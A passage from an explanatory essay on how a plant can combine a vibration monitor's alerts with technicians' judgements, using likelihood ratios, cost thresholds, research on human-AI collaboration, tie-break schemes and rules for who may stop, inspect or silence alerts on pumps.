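Engineers can also build a record faster by testing technicians on cases with known answers. They can play technicians recordings of bearings whose condition the crew later established, or ask them to examine test pumps with seeded faults. The test must include some healthy machines. Seeded faults have the same limits here as in tests of the monitor, and technicians who know they are being tested may listen harder than usual.

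Until there are results, the reviewer can use Kahneman and Klein's conditions and ask how many such faults the operator has seen and how soon he learned the outcome. Kahneman and Klein also think that peers can tell highly competent people from mediocre ones with equal experience, so it may help to ask the crew whom they would call about a fault in the middle of the night. But colleagues may also mistake confidence for skill. An operator's record also needs updating, partly because people can lose skill when they rely on a monitor.

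### A concern the operator cannot explain

Suppose the monitor has raised no alarm, but the technician says the pump "isn't right" and can't say why. The nurses couldn't explain their judgements either before the researchers interviewed them. Refusing to act without an explanation would mean ignoring some of experienced people's best judgements, but stopping the pump for every uneasy feeling would be expensive.

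The reviewer should record the concern with a probability, like any other, and then order the cheapest check that could settle it. That might mean taking a reading with a hand-held vibration meter, taking an oil sample, or having a second technician listen without knowing what the first one thought. How soon to do the check depends on the suspected fault's P-F interval. If the pump cools something dangerous, even a small probability of the fault may justify stopping it.

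While the crew is checking, someone should ask the technician when he first noticed something, which other pump sounds the way this one should, and what he expects the crew to find. The researchers asked the nurses about particulars in the same way. Asking him why he thinks so is less useful, because he has already said he doesn't know. His answers may reveal a cue, such as a change in pitch when a valve opens, that engineers can measure and add to the monitor.

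A reviewer should be more cautious when a technician gives the all-clear despite an alert and doesn't explain why. A technician can recognise trouble from a cue he can't name, but an early fault may not yet produce one. If he can't say what he checked, the reviewer should ask him to examine the part the monitor flagged and then state his probability again.

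## Combining the two judgements

Once a plant has measured the monitor and the technician separately, the reviewer can combine their signals by multiplication:

**odds of a fault after both signals = odds before × likelihood ratio of the monitor's signal × likelihood ratio of the operator's signal**

The rule holds if the two signals are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether a pump was faulty could not predict the technician's opinion any better by looking at the monitor's output.

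The earlier example had 10,000 pump-weeks, 100 faults and a monitor whose alerts had a likelihood ratio of 16. Suppose a technician also checks every pump each week without seeing the alerts. He flags 60 per cent of the faulty pumps and 10 per cent of the healthy ones, so his flag has a likelihood ratio of 6. He clears the other 40 per cent of faulty pumps and 90 per cent of healthy ones, so his all-clear has a ratio of 0.44. The absence of an alert has a ratio of 0.21 (20 divided by 95).

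The monitor has flagged the cooling-water pump and the technician says it is fine. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 16 for the flag and by 0.44 for the technician's judgement gives about 7 to 99, a probability of 6.7 per cent. The table shows all four situations. Its counts are averages, so they need not be whole numbers.

| | Pump-weeks | With a fault | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
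| **Both flag** | 97.5 | 48 | 49% |
| **Only the monitor flags** | 477.5 | 32 | 6.7% |
| **Only the operator flags** | 952.5 | 12 | 1.3% |
| **Neither flags** | 8,472.5 | 8 | 0.09% |

An alert alone gives a 13.9 per cent chance of a fault. The technician's all-clear is useful evidence because it halves that chance. If he is concerned about a pump with no alert, the chance of a fault is only slightly above the base rate of 1 per cent, because the lack of an alert nearly cancels out his concern.

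### The cost threshold

Suppose a missed fault costs 30 times as much as an inspection. An inspection is then worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 1 in 30, or 3.3 per cent. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule in odds for radiologists, who should act when the odds of disease exceed the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. For the pump, if an inspection costs 1 unit, a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs a net 29, because a faulty pump would have needed the inspection anyway. The threshold is therefore odds of 1 to 29, which is the same as a chance of 1 in 30.

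The cooling-water pump has a 6.7 per cent chance of a fault, which is above the threshold, so the crew should inspect it even though the technician is probably right that it is fine. His all-clear would justify skipping the inspection only if he caught at least 81 per cent of faults with the same false-alarm rate. A pump that only he flags has a 1.3 per cent chance of a fault, which is below the threshold for opening it. A reading with a hand-held meter costs much less, so it may still be worth taking.

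The best rule changes with the cost of a miss, even if the monitor and the technician perform exactly as before.

| Cost of a missed fault, in inspections | Pumps worth inspecting |
|---|---|
| **Under 2** | None |
| **2 to 15** | Those that both flag |
| **15 to 79** | All those the monitor flags |
| **79 to about 1,060** | All those that either flags |
| **Above about 1,060** | Every pump, every week |

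With the earlier costs of $300 for an inspection and $5,000 for a fault caught too late, the ratio is about 17, so a lone alert only just justifies opening the pump. Two people who seem to disagree about whether to trust the monitor may agree on the probability of a fault but disagree about what a breakdown would cost, so the reviewer should ask for both estimates.

The technician's view counts for more when the reviewer uses the monitor's score instead of a plain alert. Suppose 95 of the 575 alerts have scores far above the threshold, and 50 of those are real faults. These strong alerts have a likelihood ratio of 110. The other 480 alerts include 30 real faults and have a ratio of only 6.6. If the technician gives the all-clear after a strong alert, the chance of a fault is still 33 per cent, so the crew should ignore his all-clear. After a weak alert, the chance is 2.9 per cent, so the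 crew should accept it.

### When the monitor is working outside its tested conditions

Suppose the plant changes the pumps' speed, and the new readings are unlike any in the monitor's training data. The monitor's hit rate falls to 50 per cent and its false-alarm rate rises to 25 per cent. An alert now has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the absence of one has a ratio of 0.67. The technician has heard pumps run at this speed before, so he is as accurate as he was before the change.

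| | Tested conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Both flag** | 49% | 10.8% |
| **Only the monitor flags** | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| **Only the operator flags** | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| **Neither flags** | 0.09% | 0.3% |

With the threshold still at 3.3 per cent, the crew should now inspect the pump that only the technician flags and leave the one that only the monitor flags.

A reviewer who didn't notice the change and kept following the monitor would waste a lot of money. If each inspection costs 1 unit and each missed fault costs 30, following the monitor would cost the plant 4,025 units over the 10,000 pump-weeks, compared with 2,250 for following the technician. Never inspecting any pump would cost 3,000, which is still less than following the monitor.

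A lone alert still justifies an inspection as long as its likelihood ratio is at least 7.7, about half the measured value. If the monitor flags a pump under conditions that the plant's test didn't cover, the reviewer can ask whether the ratio could plausibly have fallen by more than half.

### Evidence counted twice

The 49 per cent chance of a fault in a pump that both flag holds only if the technician formed his opinion independently. If he saw the alert first and would have agreed with any alert, his concern is equally likely whether the pump is faulty or healthy. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the chance of a fault is 13.9 per cent, the same as for an alert alone.

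Most technicians who see an alert will partly follow it and partly use their own judgement. The plant can measure how much their agreement adds by looking only at pumps that had an alert. Suppose a technician agreed with 64 of the 80 true alerts (80 per cent) and 297 of the 495 false ones (60 per cent). His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, and the chance of a fault after both signals is 17.7 per cent. The plant cannot calculate this from his overall hit rate and false-alarm rate, because they also include pumps without an alert.

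The same problem arises even if neither influences the other, when the technician relies on the same sensor as the monitor. Suppose loose accelerometers cause half of the monitor's false alarms, and the technician, who watches the same vibration trend on a screen, is misled every time. Their overall error rates are the same as before, but they now both wrongly flag about 267 healthy pump-weeks instead of 50. The chance of a fault when both flag falls from 49 to about 15 per cent. Touching the bearing housing or listening to the pump would give the technician evidence that the loose sensor can't affect.

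*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much weight to give overlapping evidence. In its model, a person and an AI each hold a set of cues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The model adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which is the same as multiplying the ratios, but shrinks each logarithm to correct for the overlap. If the person and the AI are equally capable, the right weight for each is 1/(1 + overlap).

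For example, suppose the monitor's evidence and the technician's would each, on its own, multiply the odds of a fault by 16. If they share no cues, together they multiply the odds by 256, and the pump's chance of a fault is 72 per cent. If they share half their cues, the logarithm of each ratio gets a weight of two-thirds, so together they multiply the odds by about 40, and the chance of a fault is 29 per cent. If they share all their cues, together they multiply the odds by only 16.

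Ignoring this overlap is called *correlation neglect*, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration. Kong and colleagues show that it can make a person less accurate as the AI improves, if she gives the AI full weight and already has more than half of its cues. The loss of accuracy is often small. By their formula, someone who is right 76 per cent of the time would fall to about 75 per cent if the AI's only evidence were half of her own. But their model treats the two answers as equally likely initially and counts all errors equally. When faults are rare and the decision to act depends on a cost threshold, counting the alert twice can turn a 14 per cent chance of a fault into an apparent 49 per cent, which may be enough to stop a production line.

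If people already count a monitor's evidence twice, distrust of the AI can partly offset that error, so telling them to trust the monitor more may make their decisions worse.

### Simple rules and their costs

Many plants will use a fixed rule rather than calculate odds for each pump. The table compares five rules under the original conditions, with a missed fault again costing as much as 30 inspections. Under the last rule, a second technician with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate examines the pump whenever the monitor and the first technician disagree, without knowing what either concluded.

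| Rule | Inspections | Faults missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspect if either flags** | 1,527.5 | 8 | 1,767.5 |
| **Inspect only if both flag** | 97.5 | 52 | 1,657.5 |
| **Follow the monitor** | 575 | 20 | 1,175 |
| **Follow the operator** | 1,050 | 40 | 2,250 |
| **Second technician breaks ties** | 262.5 | 25.6 | 1,030.5, plus 1,430 second opinions |

Following the monitor alone does better than the two simplest ways of combining its judgement with the technician's. The tie-break does better still if each second opinion costs less than about a tenth as much as an inspection, which might be true of a ten-minute walk to the pump but not of a call-out at night.

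The tie-break figures depend on the two technicians making independent mistakes. If the second always agrees with the first, every tie is decided against the monitor and the plant in effect follows the operator, at a cost of 2,250. Two technicians who both judge bearings by ear are likely to miss the same faults, so a second technician with a vibration meter is a better choice.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses the two simplest rules for combining judgements in medical diagnosis. Requiring both parties to agree may improve accuracy when a disease is rare, because it reduces false alarms, while acting if either flags the disease may improve accuracy when it is common. This is correct for accuracy, which counts a false alarm and a miss as one error each, but it can mislead a plant. In the pump example, never inspecting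 makes 100 errors and following the monitor makes 515, so a plant that considered only accuracy would switch the monitor off. Most of the experiments described below also measure something like accuracy, so a plant should treat their rankings of schemes as suggestions to test against its own costs.

A weighted score is more flexible than these rules. It can use the natural logarithms of the likelihood ratios as points. An alert is worth 2.8 points, a concern 1.8, an all-clear minus 0.8 and no alert minus 1.6. With a threshold of 3.3 per cent, the crew inspects when the total is above about 1.2. The weights need to change with conditions. Under the unfamiliar conditions above, an alert is worth only 0.7.

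These points still assume that the two judgements are independent. With enough records of the monitor's and the operator's signals on the same pumps, an engineer can fit the weights statistically, which corrects for the overlap. A plant with few faults may get worse results from fitted weights than from unfitted ones, because the fit will partly reflect chance.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any fixed rule for turning two parties' probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will, in some settings, be less accurate than the worse of the two parties, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party. This holds even when both parties are calibrated, meaning that a fault is present in 60 per cent of the cases to which a party gives a 60 per cent chance.

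An extreme invented case shows how this can happen. The monitor gives 100 pumps a 60 per cent chance of a fault, and 60 of them are faulty. The technician also gives 100 pumps a 60 per cent chance, and 60 of those are faulty. The two groups share 40 pumps, all healthy but mounted on a loose base plate that makes them shake and sound bad. A crew that inspects only when both give 60 per cent opens those 40 pumps, finds nothing and misses all 120 faults. The monitor and the technician were each well calibrated, so the plant could have foreseen the problem only from a record of what happened when they agreed.

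Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that allow combinations to work: independence and data on how the parties behave together. The theorem shows that two good separate records don't guarantee a good combination. Because it is about the worst case, it doesn't show that a sensible rule will usually fail.

### AI as adviser

In the most common arrangement, a person sees the AI's output and then makes the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and over 95 per cent of the systems studied worked this way. The paper compared each combination with the person alone and with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

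On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The gap was 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does when deciding whether to open a pump.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the pooled studies shows both effects with the same design and an equally accurate AI. On bird photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent.

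Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. If so, a technician who is poor at diagnosing a type of fault will also be poor at deciding which alerts about it to reject. Letting people overrule the AI can then make results worse, as in the hotel-review task, where people who could choose scored 4 points lower than the AI alone.

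There are reasons to doubt that the overall result holds in every setting. The experiments varied greatly, with participants ranging from doctors to paid online volunteers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is also demanding because it uses whichever party did better in each experiment, and a plant doesn't know which is better until it has measured both.

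Participants also rarely had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers behind the result and found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as showing them whether each decision was correct. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies with such feedback, though the paper calls this finding tentative. A technician who sees what the crew found inside each pump gets this kind of feedback, and so might learn when to reject an alert.

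The same three researchers have since pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in a larger analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), and the findings are no better. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because few studies tested the AI alone. Without the outliers, that figure falls to 0.20.

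This later analysis covers generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes simple predictive models, so it is weaker evidence about pump monitors than the 2024 analysis. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. At most, a plant can conclude from this analysis that the problem persists with more capable AI.

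### Where the adviser arrangement loses accuracy

Campagner and colleagues show that combining a person's judgement with an AI's beats both parties only if disagreements are mostly settled in favour of the party that is right. If the final decision never goes against both when they agree, the combination is more accurate than either party exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI, and the AI is right in more than half of the cases where the person gives way.

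In seven clinical datasets, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The combination outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three datasets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it.

In one of the four studies, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own diagnosis 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases. They changed to the AI's answer 67 times, and 46 of those changes were correct. Their final accuracy was 77 per cent, barely above their 76 per cent without help and below the AI's 80 per cent. In another study, endoscopists assessing bowel lesions kept their own diagnosis 1,205 times and were right in 954 of those cases. Their accuracy rose from 77 per cent without help to 80 per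 cent with the AI, which was 73 per cent accurate by itself.

The AI was simulated in the knee study and in several others, and the researchers did not design the seven studies as a controlled test. A reviewer at a plant can easily make the same count of how often each kind of override was right if the log records the technician's first opinion, the monitor's output, the final decision and what the crew found. In the pump example, a missed fault costs 30 times as much as an inspection, so overrides that cancel an inspection need to be right far more than half the time.

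The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows in more detail how experts misuse good advice. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although seeing the clinical history did.

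The radiologists used the AI's predictions, since their own probabilities moved towards them. The predictions helped when the AI was confident or the radiologist was uncertain, and did harm when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident. According to the model that best fits the data, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show that too little weight alone would still leave people better off with the AI than without it, but treating overlapping evidence as independent can leave them worse off.

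Kong and colleagues found even heavier discounting among 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. Their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, but they gave the chatbot only about a quarter of the weight its evidence deserved. With the stronger of the two chatbots, the chatbot alone was more accurate than the person and the chatbot together.

A technician who watches the monitor's vibration trend is in much the same position as a radiologist who reads the same X-ray as the AI. One who puts his hand on the bearing housing or knows about last night's dry run has information more like the clinical history. The radiology results therefore support asking technicians for information the monitor lacks before asking whether they agree with it. The results don't show how much this would help in a plant, where faults are much rarer and a crew can open the machine. The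 radiologists' accuracy was also measured against the combined opinion of five senior colleagues, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

### Independent judgements with a tie-break

If people use advice badly, the plant can collect their judgements without advising them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares using AI as an adviser with a scheme called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer.

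The researchers simulated the scheme using ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding bowel lesions and spotting deepfake videos. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the answers of each possible pair of people who had judged the case unaided. They then compared the accuracy of these combinations with that of people who had seen the AI's advice.

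The tie-break scheme was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. In 16 further comparisons, the advised people also received an explanation or other detail from the AI. The scheme was clearly better in 11 of these, about equal in 2 and worse in 3. All three losses came from the hotel-review task, where unaided people were right only 51 per cent of the time, so they broke ties hardly better than chance.

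The gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. Advised people switched to the AI's answer in only 34 per cent of these cases, while an independent second person, acting as tie-breaker, chose it in 71 per cent. Advised people did better when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer in 80 per cent of disagreements, compared with 47 per cent for the tie-breaker. But the AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, so the tie-break scheme did better overall, settling about 21 correctly, compared with about 17 or 18 for advised people.

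Always following the AI would also have settled 21 of the 34 correctly. On these averages, the scheme is clearly better than giving people advice, but not clearly better than using the AI alone. It keeps a human decision behind every outcome with little or no loss of accuracy, which may be reason enough to use it where a plant wants a person to approve each shutdown.

The scheme can be more accurate than either the AI or a person alone. If the AI and each person are right 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the AI and the first person are both right in 64 per cent of cases and disagree in 32 per cent. A second person, who breaks the tie, is right in four-fifths of those disagreements, which brings the total to 89.6 per cent. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the people only 60 per cent, the total is 79.2 per cent, well below the AI alone. Berger, Analytis and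 colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, find more generally that the scheme works best when people and AI are about equally accurate and their decisions are not too closely correlated. When people and AI make nearly identical decisions, the scheme can't beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people.

A plant can test this with little extra work, because the technician's judgements during the silent run are already independent of the monitor. Adding a second technician's opinions to those records would show how many ties the plant would have had to break and how many faults it would have caught. In the pump example, ties arise in 14 per cent of pump-weeks, and in two-thirds of them the technician is concerned about a pump that has no alert. A plant with few technicians could save the second opinion for pumps whose failure would be expensive. It should also have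 its best diagnostician break the ties, since the results in *Beyond AI advice* improved markedly when the tie-breaker was a high performer.

### Dividing the cases

A different approach is to divide the cases between the monitor and the operator in advance. In *learning to defer*, engineers train a model to make predictions and to recognise cases that it should leave to a person. A pump monitor might classify bearing faults at normal speed and pass every case at start-up to the technician.

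Agarwal and colleagues tested this idea on their radiology data. They used the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who could see the prediction, and they counted the cost of the radiologist's time. The best design sent most cases to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the prediction. It would have sent many more to that third group if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. Separating the AI and the radiologist therefore compensates for people's mistakes in using the AI, and training might reduce the need for it.

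Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, also argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol, published and summarised by the radiologists' society RSNA (2025). Because he worked on both, the editorial is not independent support for the experiment. *AutoAnalysis* offers some independent support, because it found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. But that comparison was exploratory, and the studies with divided work may have differed from the others in other ways.

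Learning to defer requires records of what the monitor and the operator each concluded about the same cases, and of what was really wrong. In the pump example, a year of records would contain only 12 faults that the technician caught and the monitor missed. If the pumps ran at three speeds, there would be about four such faults at each speed, too few for a model to learn at which speed it should defer to the technician.

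Staff at a plant with so few faults can divide the cases by hand, using their knowledge of the equipment. Leaks, smells and start-up noises go to the technician if no sensor measures them, and slow changes in vibration go to the monitor. Under the theorem by Peng and colleagues, the only safe way to collaborate on the remaining cases is for one party to decide and the other to overrule only obvious mistakes. A technician who can see the accelerometer hanging from its cable should be able to cancel the alert, but feeling 95 per cent sure that the alert is wrong is not enough.

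## Dividing authority to act, stop and silence

A reviewer can work out that the cooling-water pump has a 6.7 per cent chance of a fault and still not know who may stop the pump. An apprentice in his first week has no record as a diagnostician, but he should be free to hit the emergency stop if he sees smoke. The best diagnostician's judgement of a bearing deserves a lot of weight, but that doesn't justify letting her switch off the bearing alerts on all 200 of the plant's pumps without asking anyone.

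The weight of a judgement depends on how often the person or monitor making it is right. Authority should also depend on how soon somebody has to act, whether anyone can undo the action, and the consequences of each kind of mistake. These factors differ between acting, stopping and silencing, so a plant should assign authority for each separately.

### Six powers

Anyone should be able to raise an alert, including a contractor or a cleaner who notices a puddle. Checking a pump after a mistaken alert is better than risking the loss of the pump because nobody reported a concern. The main limit is how many alerts the crew can judge properly, which the next section covers.

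An inspection can be more disruptive, depending on the method. A reading with a hand-held meter disturbs nothing, so either the monitor or the technician can request one. Opening the pump takes it out of service and may let grit into a healthy bearing, so the reviewer should normally decide, using the cost threshold from the previous section. The P-F interval sets the deadline.

People are most likely to need the power to stop the pump when they have to act quickly. The decision then depends on the chance that the pump will fail before anyone can check it, which is smaller than the chance that it has a fault. Suppose a stop costs $20,000 in lost production and a breakdown costs $400,000, so stopping is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 5 per cent. The pump has a 6.7 per cent chance of a fault. If a fault leads to failure within 60 days of the alert, with every day equally likely,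 the chance of failure in the one day before a check is only about 0.1 per cent, so the pump should keep running.

If the fault takes two hours to cause a failure and a check takes one, the chance of failure before the check ends is about 3 per cent, still too low to justify a stop. After one of the strong alerts described earlier, though, the chance of a fault is 33 per cent even with the technician's all-clear. The chance of failure before the check ends is then half that, about 17 per cent, so someone should stop the pump before checking it.

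Keeping a machine running against an alert is also a decision, although people may overlook it because it requires no action. It is harder to undo than a stop, because a stopped pump can usually be restarted, while running on may wreck it. The plant should therefore require a permit that states who holds it, the reason, when it expires and the reading at which the crew must stop the machine. For example, a permit might let the technician keep the pump running until ten the next morning, as long as a hand-held meter shows vibration below 3.5 millimetres per second. The permit should expire well within the P-F interval.

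Silencing an alert can mean muting the sound after reading the message, hiding the alert for a few hours or switching it off for good. Muting the sound is harmless. Hiding the alert makes sense while a crew replaces an accelerometer, but the next shift needs to know, and the software should restore the alert automatically. In the pump example, switching off one pump's alerts for a year would save about three inspections but miss an average of 0.4 faults that the alerts would have caught. If a missed fault costs as much as 30 inspections, that loss equals 12 inspections, so no single person should be able to switch off a pump's alerts for that long.

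Changing a threshold affects every pump that shares it and every later shift, and it is not urgent. Suppose a crew tired of false alarms raises the threshold until only the strong alerts remain. Alerts fall from 575 a year to 95, which the crew notices within weeks. The plant also misses 30 of the 80 faults it was catching, but people discover this much later, when pumps fail. The change saves 480 inspections, but the missed faults lose the plant the equivalent of 900. The power to change thresholds belongs to the engineers who measured the monitor, together with the reviewer, and they should replay old data at the new threshold before they adopt it.

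### A decision table for the four situations

The table applies these powers to a pump whose breakdown would be expensive. A fast fault is one that may cause a failure before the next ordinary inspection.

| | Slow fault | Fast fault, safe to stop | Fast fault, dangerous to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both flag** | Order parts and open the pump within days | Stop at once, then inspect | Start the standby or cut the load, then call the shift manager |
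| **Only the monitor flags** | Inspect, unless the alert is weak and the technician has checked the pump | Check by hand at once, and stop if nobody can check in time | Ready the standby, check by hand and run on a short permit |
| **Only the operator flags** | Take a hand-held reading the same day | The operator may stop without asking | The operator may start the standby without asking |
| **Neither flags** | Keep running, with occasional random inspections | Keep running | Keep running, and test the standby on schedule |

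The second row applies only when the monitor is working in conditions its test covered. Outside them, the crew should take the operator's concern more seriously than a lone alert, as the earlier example with changed pump speeds showed. The table is also written for a site with somebody present. If the pump runs unattended at night, "stop if nobody can check in time" means an automatic stop, and the plant has to decide beforehand whether to allow one.

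### Levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) supplied the usual vocabulary for that decision in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The paper divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

The paper uses a ten-level scale for choosing and carrying out actions. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at levels 2 and 3 it lists options, and at level 4 it suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out that action if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. Levels 8 and 9 leave the person progressively less informed, and at level 10 the computer acts without regard to anyone.

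Level 5 (approval) and level 6 (veto) have the same result whenever somebody answers. Suppose the technician can't be reached for one alert in ten. At level 5, one in ten of the necessary stops doesn't happen. At level 6, all the necessary stops happen, but so do the needless ones he would have vetoed. The plant should therefore choose between the two levels based on what should happen when nobody answers.

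One monitor can work at several levels at once. It might order a hand-held reading at level 7, stop a pump at level 6 if that pump has a standby, and suggest opening the pump at level 4. Its authority to change its own threshold should not exceed level 4.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effect on the people who work with it, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They put the automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions second. For a pump that could injure someone, a plant may reasonably reverse that order.

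Drawing on studies of process control, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the engineer David Kaber that models like this scale may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions differ from observations. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists another objection that Kaber discusses, that the levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. A plant can use the scale to write down what its software may do, but it should test the arrangement with its own crew and name a responsible person beside each level.

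### Either may trigger, neither alone may cancel

Much of the decision table follows the rule that either the monitor or the operator may trigger a safe action, but neither alone may cancel one. The rule is asymmetric because a needless stop usually loses some hours of production, while a wrongly cancelled stop may destroy the machine or injure someone.

In the pump example, the monitor or the technician flags about 1,528 pump-weeks a year, and only 92 of them contain a fault. If the rule let every flag stop a pump, the plant would make nearly 16 needless stops for each useful one. Both parties therefore need a higher bar for stopping a pump than for raising an alert.

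Suppose the monitor may stop a pump only on a strong alert. The technician may stop one only when he is sure, which happens in 30 per cent of faulty pump-weeks and 0.5 per cent of healthy ones. When the technician or a colleague reviews the monitor's stops, each clears 40 per cent of the faulty pumps and 90 per cent of the healthy ones, as before. If all these mistakes are independent, the results are as follows.

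| Rule | Stops | Faults caught | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the monitor may stop** | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| **Either may stop, nobody may cancel** | 159 | 65 | 94 |
| **Either may stop, two technicians together may cancel the monitor's stop** | 115 | 57 | 58 |
| **Either may stop, one technician may cancel the monitor's stop** | 99 | 45 | 54 |

Requiring a second technician to agree before anyone cancels a stop adds only four needless stops and catches 12 more faults. As with the tie-break, the benefit depends on the second technician judging independently.

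Even two independent all-clears may not be enough to justify cancelling the monitor's stop. Forbidding cancellation altogether catches another 8 faults but causes 44 more stops. This is worthwhile if catching a fault in time saves more than about six times the cost of a stop. In such a plant, only a checkable fact, such as a broken sensor, should cancel the monitor's stop.

The rule also keeps the monitor from overriding the operator's stops. In the example, the technician stops 64 pumps without a strong alert from the monitor, and 15 of them are faulty. A manager who restarted them because the screen looked normal would restart a faulty pump nearly one time in four, so the crew should inspect each pump first.

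A plant can apply the rule only after it has worked out which action is safe for each machine. Stopping a pump that cools a chemical reactor may let the reactor overheat, and a pilot can't treat shutting down an engine in flight as the cautious choice. For the reactor pump, the safe action is to start the standby pump and confirm its flow before stopping the first. If there is no standby, the safe action may be to reduce the feed to the reactor. Where every available action is dangerous, the asymmetric rule doesn't determine which to take, and the senior person on duty has to compare the risks, preferably with a procedure engineers wrote in advance. The conventional safety trip stays outside this arrangement, and neither the monitor nor the technician should be able to cancel it.

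Needless stops carry another risk that the table leaves out. A crew that has restarted the same healthy pump five times may find a way to bypass the monitor. After two stops in which inspectors find nothing, the plant can limit the monitor to sending alerts about that pump until engineers find the cause. This is safer than a bypass improvised by the crew because everyone knows about the change.

### Automatic work orders or human triage

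A plant can more easily let software order an inspection than a stop, because an inspection is much less drastic. In *Closing the Insight-to-Action Gap*, Agrawal, global head of data science at the aluminium producer Novelis, argues for letting software order inspections. He says predictive maintenance fails mainly in the handoff from detection to response. An alert appears on a dashboard, and the engineer may not see it or may not know how to respond. By the time somebody creates a work order, the chance to act early has often passed.

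In Agrawal's design, a serious alert automatically creates a work order with the machine's identity, the sensor values and the logic behind the alert, without an engineer having to read the alert first. He calls this manual triage the largest cause of delay in traditional monitoring. He also wants the system to link each alert to the work that followed and its outcome, so that engineers can improve the model. He reports a substantial reduction in unplanned downtime at one site but gives no figures, so his case rests mostly on his reasoning.

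The argument for triage is that a person may know a fact the software lacks, such as the loose accelerometer in the earlier example. A person may also recognise that forty alerts on one morning have a single cause, where the software would create forty orders. Agrawal himself limits automatic orders to high-confidence alerts, because an order for every threshold alarm would create a backlog and reduce trust in the system.

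The pump example supports that limit. The plant should inspect after a strong alert even if the technician gives the all-clear, so triage can only delay the job unless he has a fact such as the loose accelerometer. Triage can save inspections on the 480 weak alerts, however. A technician who judged them all would save 417 inspections but miss 12 faults. If a missed fault costs as much as 30 inspections, the net gain is only 57 inspections. Losing two more faults while alerts wait in his queue would more than cancel that gain, even before the plant pays for his time.

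Triage is more useful when the crew is short-staffed. Automatically ordering an inspection for every alert would produce 11.5 inspections a week, while triaging the weak alerts would reduce that to about 3. Without triage, a crew that can manage 6 a week would fall behind by 5.5 a week. After ten weeks, a new order would wait about nine weeks, which is too long to catch a fault that develops in two months.

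An automatic order should be for an inspection only, and the people who see the pump should choose the repair. Managers should also check who can change the settings. In Agrawal's design, plant engineers adjust severity thresholds and escalation rules through a simple interface. That makes the system easier to tune, but it also lets one person easily change a threshold for everyone.

### The East Palestine derailment

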